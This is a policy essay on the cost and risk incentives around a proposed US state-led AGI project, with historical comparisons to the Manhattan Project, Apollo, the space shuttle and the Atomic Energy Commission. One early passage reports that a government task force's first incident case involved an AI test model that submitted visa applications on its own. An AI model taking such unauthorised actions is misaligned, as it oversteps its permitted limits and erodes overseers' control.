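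Clayton has spoken mostly about the danger of falling behind. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that being first would make it easier to deal with other risks. Like Kuiken's answer to Axios, this addresses risks from an adversary but not loss of control, which rushing could make more likely.

In an interview a few days before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He said that the government had promoted aviation and safety at the same time and would do the same with AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's main duties.

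The Force has paid some attention to the dangers of American systems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and it expects the industry to do most of the risk management.

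### Officials who hold back

National-security officials sometimes restrict their own systems. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In November 2024, three days before the commission published its recommendation, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

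The US and Chinese governments have kept talking. In November 2026 Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced an event on their formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents. An official who cared only about making China look threatening would have little reason to support either. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the country hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Allowing the sales isn't a safety measure, but it shows that commercial interests can win against officials who want to race.

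A safety failure can also end careers, even when nobody is hurt. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing the warheads were on board. After it emerged that the Air Force had also sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out its civilian head and its top general in June 2008.

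Blame was easy to assign in that case because the Air Force had sole custody of the weapons and detailed rules for handling them. An AGI project could make blame similarly easy to assign by naming the official who must approve each new model and writing down the conditions for approval. In the example of the careful and fast plans, the official would prefer the careful plan once the chance of being blamed for an accident rose above 60 per cent.

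Heavier blame could also tempt officials to hide accidents. The Force currently expects companies to report their failures to the government. If the government ran the project, the officials receiving those reports might themselves be responsible for the failures.

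## What would the project cost, and would its suppliers gain from a low first estimate?

A state-led AGI project would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it for chips and the data centres that house them. Suppliers would gain from a low first estimate if it won approval for the project and they could charge more later. A supplier with no serious competitor might do better with a high estimate.

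### What would the money buy?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a detailed estimate in July 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025). It assumes that the government starts the project, combines private companies' AI chips, and spends as large a share of GDP on computing as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme took at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

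Three years of spending at the Apollo level would total $732 billion. Berg and Ho reserve a fifth of this for costs other than hardware, and assume that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. If the chips bought with the rest trained a single model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extrapolating from Nvidia's sales instead gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

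Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, the same size as the run Belfield thought possible by 2030. They also think that combining existing chips, with little other help, would bring progress forward by about a year.

Berg and Ho start from a budget and calculate how much computing it would buy. Nobody knows whether 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be enough for AGI, so the project could cost less or much more. They also assume ample money and political support, and leave out how the project's own demand would affect chip prices. If that demand raised prices by a quarter, the same budget would buy a fifth less hardware.

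A cost estimate published only eight months after the commission's recommendation relied largely on public data. The commissioners could therefore have given Congress at least a rough range, even if they did not usually price their proposals.

### Why the name suggests too small a sum

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, which Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* converts to between $30 billion and $50 billion today. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count the technology site Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. At that rate, nearly $2 billion a day, the four companies would spend the Manhattan Project's cost in today's dollars in 15 to 25 days.

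Apollo is a better guide to what the project would cost. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) used NASA's old budget submissions to calculate that Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

| Spending | Amount in recent dollars | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, entire cost | $30–50 billion | 4–7% |
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $122 billion | 17% |
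| One year at NASA's peak share of GDP | $244 billion | 34% |
| Apollo, entire cost | $309 billion | 43% |
| Three years at NASA's peak share of GDP | $732 billion | 101% |

Some of the companies' $725 billion pays for things other than developing AGI, including machines that serve today's customers and Amazon's warehouses. But a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year would still be only a sixth as large as the companies' total investment. To get ahead of them, the government would have to spend far more or take over some of their machines.

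Some people hear "Manhattan Project" and think of an enormous national effort, with no particular sum in mind. The name is more likely to mislead a legislator who looks up the original budget and adjusts it for inflation.

### What can a headline figure leave out?

People often say Apollo cost about $20 billion. Dreier traces this figure to the program's $20.6 billion in direct costs for spacecraft, rockets and operations. It leaves out another $5.2 billion for salaries, overhead and ground facilities such as the Kennedy Space Center. Including these costs as well as the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared for Apollo brings the total to $28 billion.

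A figure for an AGI project could leave out several similar costs:

- Power. Berg and Ho estimate that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas plants of that capacity might cost $8 billion to build. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost another $3.9 billion.
- Security. The project would need guarded buildings, vetted staff and protection against foreign spies. Berg and Ho give no separate amount for this.
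- Safety research. This includes testing each model and paying independent evaluators. Berg and Ho don't give an amount for this either.
- Upkeep. Berg and Ho assume that AI hardware loses its value over four years. On that assumption, $586 billion of hardware, their share of the three-year budget, would lose about $146 billion of its value every year.
- Compensation. Berg and Ho value the AI-training hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion. If the government took it over, it would have to pay the owners. Buying a whole company could cost much more: Anthropic alone is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

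Power is the most visible item on this list but one of the cheapest, so leaving it out would distort the total far less than leaving out upkeep or compensation. Safety research might also be cheap compared with chips, but if it had no budget, managers could put off the work until they had money to spare.

### How good were the first estimates for the bomb and Apollo?

In October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, to find out whether an atomic bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further approval, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By December 1942 the War Department had authorised $85 million. Bush then wrote to Roosevelt that the full programme would cost $400 million and could produce six bombs in the first half of 1945.

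The final cost was about five times Bush's $400 million estimate. Atomic Archive says the report accompanying his letter itemised $500 million, which would make it four times. Both estimates were much too low, but Bush doesn't seem to have been trying to make the project look cheap. In the letter, published by the National Security Archive (1942), he called $400 million a "serious figure" and warned that scientists had raised their estimate of how much material each bomb would need. They were still pursuing three methods of producing that material and didn't think they could safely drop any.

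Bush was less open with Congress. He told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, and proposed that the president obtain the remaining $315 million to spend at his discretion. Bush also asked for authority to make the government liable for sums that nobody could yet determine. Roosevelt approved the programme 12 days later.

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961, raised the estimate for Apollo before asking for the money. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, NASA's estimators put the cost at about $7 billion and managers raised that to $10–12 billion. Within hours, Webb raised it to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* retells a slightly different version from a biography of Webb. In that version, he complained that his staff had assumed everything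 would work every time. Their estimate rose from $10 billion to $13 billion, and he told Congress to expect more than $20 billion.

The size of Apollo's overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. By Dreier's figures, the total cost was 29 per cent higher than Webb's $20 billion, but direct costs were only 3 per cent higher. The total was almost four times the estimators' $7 billion. Slides on cost estimation by Wilson and Stelly, in *NASA JCL*, list cost growth of 64 per cent for the programme. If that refers to the full $25.8 billion, their starting estimate was about $15.7 billion, well below Webb's.

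Webb had good reason to ask for more than he expected to need, because NASA had to return to Congress every year and Congress could refuse. Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* reports that a House committee cut $474 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request for 1964. A high first estimate can protect an agency against such cuts, so Webb's may have been a bargaining position as much as a candid forecast.

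NASA chose North American Aviation to build the Apollo command and service modules in November 1961, and by the following spring the company's estimate had risen substantially. The company may have bid low deliberately or raised its estimate after studying the design more closely. Edward Weiler, a former head of science at NASA, thinks deliberately low bids are common. "You bid optimistically," he said in remarks reported by Big Think, adding that defence contractors do it too. *Psychology of Cost Estimating* (Prince, 2024) finds that costs grew in 84 per cent of 156 NASA projects, and by half or more in almost 30 per cent.

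### What would suppliers gain?

Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, a project on the scale of Apollo would spend about $195 billion a year on hardware. A multiyear contract would also protect suppliers against a fall in demand. Memory makers, for example, have to build factories years before they know what their chips will sell for, so a guaranteed order would move some of that risk to the taxpayer. A gas plant can run for decades, so its owner would want the government to promise to buy power long after the first AI chips were obsolete.

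Cloud companies may soon find such guarantees more attractive. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to cover the difference, and a long government contract would make borrowing easier.

A DX rating would help a data-centre builder waiting for transformers more than it would help a chip maker that already sells everything it can produce. Suppliers may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, so the chip maker could lose money on a rated order if another customer had offered more for faster delivery.

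Nvidia has another reason to be wary of a state-led project. It sells to several rich companies that compete for its chips. A project that combined their purchases would be one very large buyer, which could bargain the price down.

### How buy-in works

In a buy-in, a supplier wins a contract by bidding low and recovers the difference through later changes to the contract. Suppose a government offers a fixed-price contract for a supercomputer that would cost either of two companies $9.5 billion to build. The first company bids $10 billion, which would give it a profit of $500 million. The second bids $8 billion and wins, although it would lose $1.5 billion at that price.

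Two years later the government wants an upgrade. Either company could build it for $5 billion, but switching to the first company would cost another $3 billion to rewrite software and retrain staff. The second company can therefore charge almost $8 billion. It makes about $3 billion on the upgrade and about $1.5 billion overall. Congress has now paid about $16 billion for a project it approved at $8 billion.

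The second company is betting on the upgrade order, and would expect to make money if its chance of getting that order at that price were above 50 per cent. A government could discourage this bet by buying a fixed-price option on the upgrade at the start, or by requiring software that runs on any supplier's chips.

Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. This makes a low estimate much less risky for the supplier. If the supplier estimates $8 billion with a fixed fee of $400 million, and the work costs $9.5 billion, the government pays $9.9 billion and the supplier still earns its fee. Governments use these contracts when nobody knows enough to set a sensible fixed price, which would be true of much of an AGI project.

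| Contract and outcome | Figure Congress sees first | What the government pays | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, low bid, no upgrade | $8 billion | $8 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Fixed price, low bid, then an upgrade | $8 billion | $16 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost-plus, low estimate, no upgrade | $8.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.4 billion |

A supplier would prefer a high estimate if it had no competitor and the estimate was going to become the price, or if the government set the supplier's fee as a percentage of the estimate. Suppliers may also disagree about which part of the budget should be high. A chip maker would want a total low enough for Congress to approve, with as much of it as possible for chips. Leaving out upkeep and security would lower the total and leave more room in it for chips.

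### Shared supercomputers and free credits

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two supercomputers with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. The machines, Lux and Discovery, are for scientific research, not AGI. Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) quotes an official as saying that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes this arrangement only for Lux. Discovery came through a traditional competitive purchase.

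The department put public and private investment in the two machines at more than $1 billion, but did not say how much was public. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the laboratories' spokespeople, when asked about the new machines, gave no further details of the funding. The amount of electricity the machines would use was also uncertain. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called them "hundreds of megawatts-type systems", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration signing $1 billion supercomputer deal*.

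This arrangement could make a machine look almost free to the taxpayer. If AMD paid for all of Lux's hardware, the government would have no hardware to buy, but it would still provide the site and give up part of the computing power. A full estimate of the cost would have to include the value of both.

A day later the department announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle that includes Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* puts Solstice's power at 200 megawatts. Berg and Ho's training run would need 37 times as much power.

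Nvidia is the supplier best placed to raise its prices later. In an April 2026 letter to the energy and defence secretaries, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Nvidia's chips powered more than 76 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Nvidia had also bought SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, a program that decides which job a supercomputer runs next. Nvidia had committed to keeping Slurm free, but Warren pointed out that this might not cover every future feature. If a laboratory's software worked best on Nvidia's chips, switching to AMD would be expensive, as in the upgrade example.

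On 8 October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, the programme that uses AI for scientific research, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. They will provide computing credits and software tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House didn't explain how it had valued these or how long they would last. Credits usually cost a company less to supply than their face value. For example, if a company charges $100 for computing that costs it $40 to supply, a $1 billion pledge of credits costs it $400 million.

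The credits could work like a low first bid, since scientists who build their tools on one company's system may keep paying for it after the credits run out. Amazon's cloud business will provide up to $50 million over three years as credits on existing contracts, according to MeriTalk. Thayer, in Townhall, wants the government to treat the $2.4 billion as a "down payment" on curing cancer. The pledges may also be a gift to science, good publicity or a way to please the White House, and none of the companies has promised that there will be no further costs.

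Government spending on Genesis has also grown. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the following year. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an expansion from one department to more than 15 agencies, so the growth reflects a wider programme rather than a cost overrun. But anyone who had approved Genesis as an Energy Department project would now have a much bigger one.

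### Investors and talk of catastrophe

Aschenbrenner is an investor as well as an advocate. He disclosed in *Situational Awareness* that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that his hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion and was betting on chip, infrastructure and power companies. Those companies would be among the main suppliers to an AGI project.

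His interest, though, favours a high estimate. The fund gains if other investors come to believe that spending on AI will be enormous, and his forecast of a computing cluster costing more than $1 trillion encourages that belief. He may also believe the forecast himself, and the fund is evidence that he does, since someone who expects AGI soon would naturally both write about it and invest in it.

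Chip makers gain from a low estimate of the danger under almost any kind of contract, but from a low estimate of the cost only under some. If warnings of catastrophe led governments to slow AI development, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling end-of-the-world stories. Huang wasn't promoting a state-led project in either case, and he may well believe what he said.

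### Who could catch a low estimate?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of most bills once a committee has approved them, could warn Congress that a project would cost far more than its advocates claimed. But its estimate covers the bill as written, so if a bill funded only the first two years, CBO wouldn't have to estimate the cost of the finished project.

The Pentagon has cost estimators in the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which is separate from the offices that manage weapons programmes. If the cost of a major weapons programme rises 25 per cent above its current baseline, or 50 per cent above its original one, the programme faces cancellation unless the Pentagon investigates the cause and restructures it. These rules might not apply if the Energy Department ran the AGI project, or if the government rented computing power as a service.

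NASA's estimators run a computer simulation of a project many times, varying what might go wrong. If 70 per cent of the runs finish within both the budget and the schedule, the plan has a joint confidence level of 70 per cent. Wilson and Stelly caution that the result is valid only for the plan the estimators entered. Estimators could use this method for an AGI project's buildings and power plants, since they have many earlier ones to learn from, but they would have no comparable record of how many training runs it takes to reach AGI.

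The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits ongoing projects, but finding an overrun doesn't always lead to cancellation. NASA announced in 2018 that developing the James Webb Space Telescope would cost $800 million more than the $8 billion limit Congress had set, AIP reported. Congress let the project continue. By then NASA had spent most of the money, and cancelling would have left it without the telescope.

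Secrecy would make all of this harder. CBO and GAO have staff with security clearances, but they can't publish classified figures. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into waste in war contracts, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Truman didn't get a full briefing until he became president in 1945, when the government had already spent most of the $2 billion.

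An AGI project's spending would be difficult to hide so completely today. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and satellites can photograph a data centre and its power plants. Outsiders could use that evidence to estimate the cost of the hardware without seeing the contracts.

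## Did earlier state projects understate their dangers more than their costs?

The record doesn't show that earlier state projects consistently understated their dangers more than their costs. In the best-known case, managers of the American space shuttle in the 1980s put the chance of losing one about 1,500 times too low, while NASA's cost promises in the early 1970s were 12 to 18 times too low. But NASA's risk and cost estimates from the same year, 1972, were wrong by about the same factor. Estimates for American nuclear reactors show a similar pattern. On Apollo, the best-known risk estimate was far too pessimistic.

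### What NASA promised the shuttle would cost

The space shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that carried people and cargo into orbit from 1981 to 2011. In 1969 a senior NASA official set a goal that implied a cost of $1 million to $2.5 million a flight, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. By the early 1970s NASA was promising 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each, as the policy analyst Roger Pielke recalled in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). Marginal cost is the cost of flying one more mission, so it leaves out the shuttle's development and most of the staff and buildings that NASA would pay for anyway.

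In *Space Shuttle Costs*, Pielke (2011) and his colleague Rad Byerly calculated that the United States spent more than $192 billion, in 2010 dollars, on the shuttle programme from 1971 to 2010. The shuttle flew 131 times in that period, at an average cost of about $1.2 billion a flight over its operating years, or $1.5 billion with development included.

One 1971 dollar was worth about $4.43 in 2010, by the price index Pielke used. If NASA's promised cost of $15 million per flight was in 1971 prices, it would be $67 million in 2010 dollars, and the shuttle cost 18 times that. This comparison is unfair to NASA because it compares a promised marginal cost with an actual average cost.

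A fairer comparison uses figures from *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), which GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote at Senator Walter Mondale's request. NASA's estimates implied that launching 581 flights by 1990 would cost $16.1 billion in 1971 dollars, including development. That is $27.7 million a flight, or $123 million in 2010 dollars. The actual average was $1.5 billion, 12 times as high.

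NASA forecast the space shuttle programme's total spending much more accurately than its number of flights. By the end of 1990 the programme had cost about $98 billion in 2010 dollars, 38 per cent more than NASA's estimate of $71 billion, although that estimate included a reusable "space tug" that NASA never built. The shuttle had flown fewer than 40 times, instead of the 581 that NASA had forecast. A legislator who watched only the budget would have seen an ordinary overrun and missed the much larger shortfall in flights.

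NASA had a strong incentive to forecast many flights. A reusable spacecraft is expensive to develop and, in theory, cheap to fly, so each extra flight makes it look like a better investment. The White House budget office had required NASA to hire outside economists. Their study, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), reported that, at a 10 per cent interest rate, about 500 flights would justify spending $12.8 billion on development, and about 850 would justify $20 billion. Its updated case assumed between 514 and 624 flights from 1979 to 1990.

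Those forecasts had some basis. Heiss and Morgenstern calculated that American space activity in the late 1960s had been equivalent to 61 shuttle flights a year. They also wrote that the government should build the system only if someone could show conclusively what it was for.

GAO was less convinced that the shuttle would save money. Between March 1972 and April 1973, during the audit, NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779, and the saving it claimed over ordinary rockets grew from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. The auditors used the earlier forecast and NASA's own figures, discounted future costs at 10 per cent a year, and found the shuttle slightly more expensive than existing rockets by 1990. They advised Congress not to make cost the main reason for choosing it.

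NASA also understated the shuttle's cost by defining it narrowly. It told Congress that the shuttle would put a pound of cargo into orbit for about $160. That figure left out $8.1 billion in development and procurement costs and assumed that every shuttle would fly full. In NASA's flight plan, the average load was only about 12 per cent of capacity. Using those loads and including the missing costs, GAO calculated $3,500 a pound, 22 times as much. NASA had openly stated the full-load assumption, so its claim was accurate but very misleading about the price.

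### The chance of losing a shuttle

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Each accident killed seven people.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

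The managers' figure was 1,000 times lower than the engineers' and nearly 1,500 times lower than the actual rate of loss. Two accidents are too few to measure the risk precisely, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. Even if the true risk was 1 in 550, the managers' figure was about 180 times too low. If their figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

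The figure has an odd history. NASA wanted to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter that carried plutonium, and a presidential directive required someone to estimate the chance of an accident that would scatter it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the resulting studies:

- J. H. Wiggins, a consulting company, reported between 1979 and 1982. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 34 launches and once in 59. The committee overseeing the contract decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each of the shuttle's boosters, and 1 in 10,000 as an alternative.
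- Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed this work for the Air Force in 1983. It concluded that the record suggested a booster failure rate of about 1 in 100.
- NASA's Johnson Space Center published its own study in 1985. It gave a fracture in a booster's case or joints, the kind of failure that would destroy Challenger, a probability of 1 in 100,000.

The Johnson figure therefore covered only one kind of failure that could lead to the loss of a shuttle. But in March 1986, five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer told a House committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He was treating NASA's goal as an estimate of the shuttle's actual risk.

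Even NASA's own accounts of its risk estimate before Challenger differ. A later head of shuttle operations told the Los Angeles Times that the estimate had been 1 in 10,000 (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*), which would have been about 150 times too low.

All of these risk estimates come from the 1980s, when the shuttle was flying or about to fly. NASA produced them for the approval of a nuclear payload, but it made its cost promises to win approval for the shuttle itself. The ratio of the two errors is therefore weak evidence of whether NASA's managers were more tempted to understate danger or cost.

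NASA did make an assumption about risk in 1972, though, when it worked out how many shuttles to buy. It told GAO it had assumed it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights. The actual loss rate was about 15 times higher.

| NASA's estimate | Figure | Outcome | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost per flight, early 1970s | $67 million | $1.2 billion | 18 |
| Cost per flight with development, 1972 | $123 million | $1.5 billion | 12 |
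| Chance of losing a shuttle, 1972 | At most 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 135 | 15 |
| Chance of losing a shuttle, before Challenger, as an official later recalled | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 135 | 150 |
| Chance of losing a shuttle, managers in the mid-1980s | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 135 | 1,500 |

The dollar figures are in 2010 prices. Judging by the 1972 estimates, NASA understated the danger only slightly more than the cost, and two accidents are too few to establish such a small difference.

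The auditors doubted the 1972 risk assumption too. They used the crash rates of other aircraft to estimate how many shuttles NASA might lose in 581 flights. The estimate was one or two based on airliners and the X-15 rocket plane, and about 12 based on the F-111, a new military jet. At the shuttle's actual loss rate, NASA would have lost eight or nine.

The mid-1980s figure is harder to excuse because managers had more evidence by then. According to Feynman, the official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA answered that such records came from unmanned rockets, and that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

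The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. A retrospective NASA study, reported by collectSPACE, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If those odds are right, NASA had a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without losing a shuttle. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents had revealed the main dangers, eventually almost tenfold. Her analysis uses knowledge that nobody had in 1985, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 may still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time.

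Some of the same mistakes made the shuttle both expensive and dangerous. NASA designed its main engines to last 55 missions, but Feynman found that mechanics had to replace one of the high-pressure fuel pumps every three or four missions. Each replacement cost money and was a warning about reliability. The promised flight rate added to the danger, because engineers couldn't meet it under the original safety criteria. Feynman described how NASA relaxed those criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that shuttles could fly on time.

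### Did NASA's managers know better?

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and didn't claim to know which was true. The managers might have wanted to assure the government that NASA was perfect so that its funding would continue, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would have meant that they were barely communicating with their own engineers.

The strongest evidence of deliberate misrepresentation is Teledyne's review of the Wiggins study. IEEE Spectrum quotes its criticism of the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction", meaning that the people paying for the estimate appeared to have told the analysts what to assume. But the sponsors had argued that the historical failures included motors designed 10 to 20 years earlier and that NASA had improved the shuttle's boosters. These were poor grounds for cutting the risk estimate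 by a factor of 20 or more, but the sponsors may have believed them.

Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, thought the fight to save an unpopular programme had led some colleagues to "confuse desire with reality". This would be optimism bias, though the fear of losing funding encouraged it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the Challenger launch expecting to find misconduct. She concluded instead that managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely thought the risk acceptable, as Harry Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. They had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, and had gradually come to treat this as normal because the shuttles kept coming back. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

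Vaughan's conclusion is about the decision to launch, not whether NASA exaggerated when it sold the programme. According to Jones, she also found that the need to make the shuttle a commercial success had led to misrepresentations of its safety, cost and schedule.

### Fallout and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War. From 1954 it also both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency.

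Between 1951 and 1962, the AEC conducted about 100 atmospheric nuclear tests at its Nevada site. Before the tests began, it distributed a notice that health authorities expected no danger outside the bombing range. In a 1957 booklet, it told nearby residents that their best action was not to worry about fallout.

Forty years later, the National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests had given the average American's thyroid gland a radiation dose of about 2 rads. Most of it came from radioactive iodine that fell on pasture and passed into cows' milk. Researchers later estimated that the radiation would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, which most people survive, with a central estimate of 49,000 cases.

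The AEC's claim of "no danger" implies a risk of zero, so nobody can calculate how many times too low its estimate was. If 49,000 cases occurred among about 160 million people, the average person's risk rose by about 1 in 3,300. Many readers of the booklet therefore had little reason to worry about themselves, but young children who drank milk from contaminated pastures had much more reason to worry.

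Some of this was ignorance. In the early 1950s the AEC mainly measured radiation from outside the body and paid little attention to contamination of milk. But it knew that fallout travelled a long way. After fallout from the first Nevada tests threatened photographic film at Eastman Kodak's factory in New York state, the AEC agreed to warn film companies about future tests, but it gave dairy farmers no comparable warning.

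A court came close to establishing that officials intended to deceive. Thousands of sheep died in and around Utah after nuclear tests in 1953, and in 1956 a federal judge rejected the ranchers' claim that fallout had killed them. In 1982 the same judge ruled that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence and pressuring witnesses. An appeals court reversed him, finding that the ranchers hadn't proved fraud. In 1990 Congress apologised to people the tests had harmed and set up a compensation fund, but the apology doesn't establish that officials lied.

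### Reactor accidents and the liability cap

In March 1957 the AEC did publish an alarming study of nuclear power by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They estimated that, in the worst case they considered, an accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. They couldn't calculate how likely such an accident was, but the experts they consulted guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each reactor.

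By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and Brookhaven began updating its 1957 study. Its working papers included scenarios with as many as 45,000 deaths, 13 times the 1957 figure. The AEC told its oversight committee in Congress that the damage could be greater than the earlier study had suggested, but didn't publish the new numbers. They came out in 1973, after critics of nuclear power demanded the papers under the Freedom of Information Act.

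The AEC deliberately withheld the new figure, although it had published the same kind of number in 1957. By 1965 it had a growing industry to protect. Its defenders can say that the figure described only how bad an accident could be, and that readers would have ignored how unlikely one was, but the AEC could have published it with an explanation.

The 1957 study also influenced a law on who would pay for an accident. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for each reactor. Equipment makers and electricity companies told Congress that they couldn't risk their businesses without more protection, even as they and the AEC described a serious accident as extremely unlikely. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in September 1957, provided up to $500 million more in government cover. It also limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the damage in Brookhaven's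 worst case. Victims would have borne the rest unless Congress later voted more money.

The industry's desire for a cap on liability doesn't prove that it disbelieved its own assurances, though critics have often taken it that way. A company can sincerely think an accident very unlikely and still want a cap. If the chance of a $7 billion accident were 1 in 100,000 a year, the average annual loss would be only $70,000, but a single accident would bankrupt almost any company that had to pay for it.

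The liability cap did weaken the industry's reason to find out whether the risk was so low. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the average annual loss would rise from $70,000 to $7 million. But liability was capped at $560 million, and insurers and the government covered all of it, so an operator would bear little of that increase except through its insurance premiums.

### Did reactors melt more often than expected?

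In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the first full numerical estimate of reactor risk. The AEC had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it. The team's best estimate was that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. At that rate, a group of 100 reactors would have a meltdown about once in 200 years.

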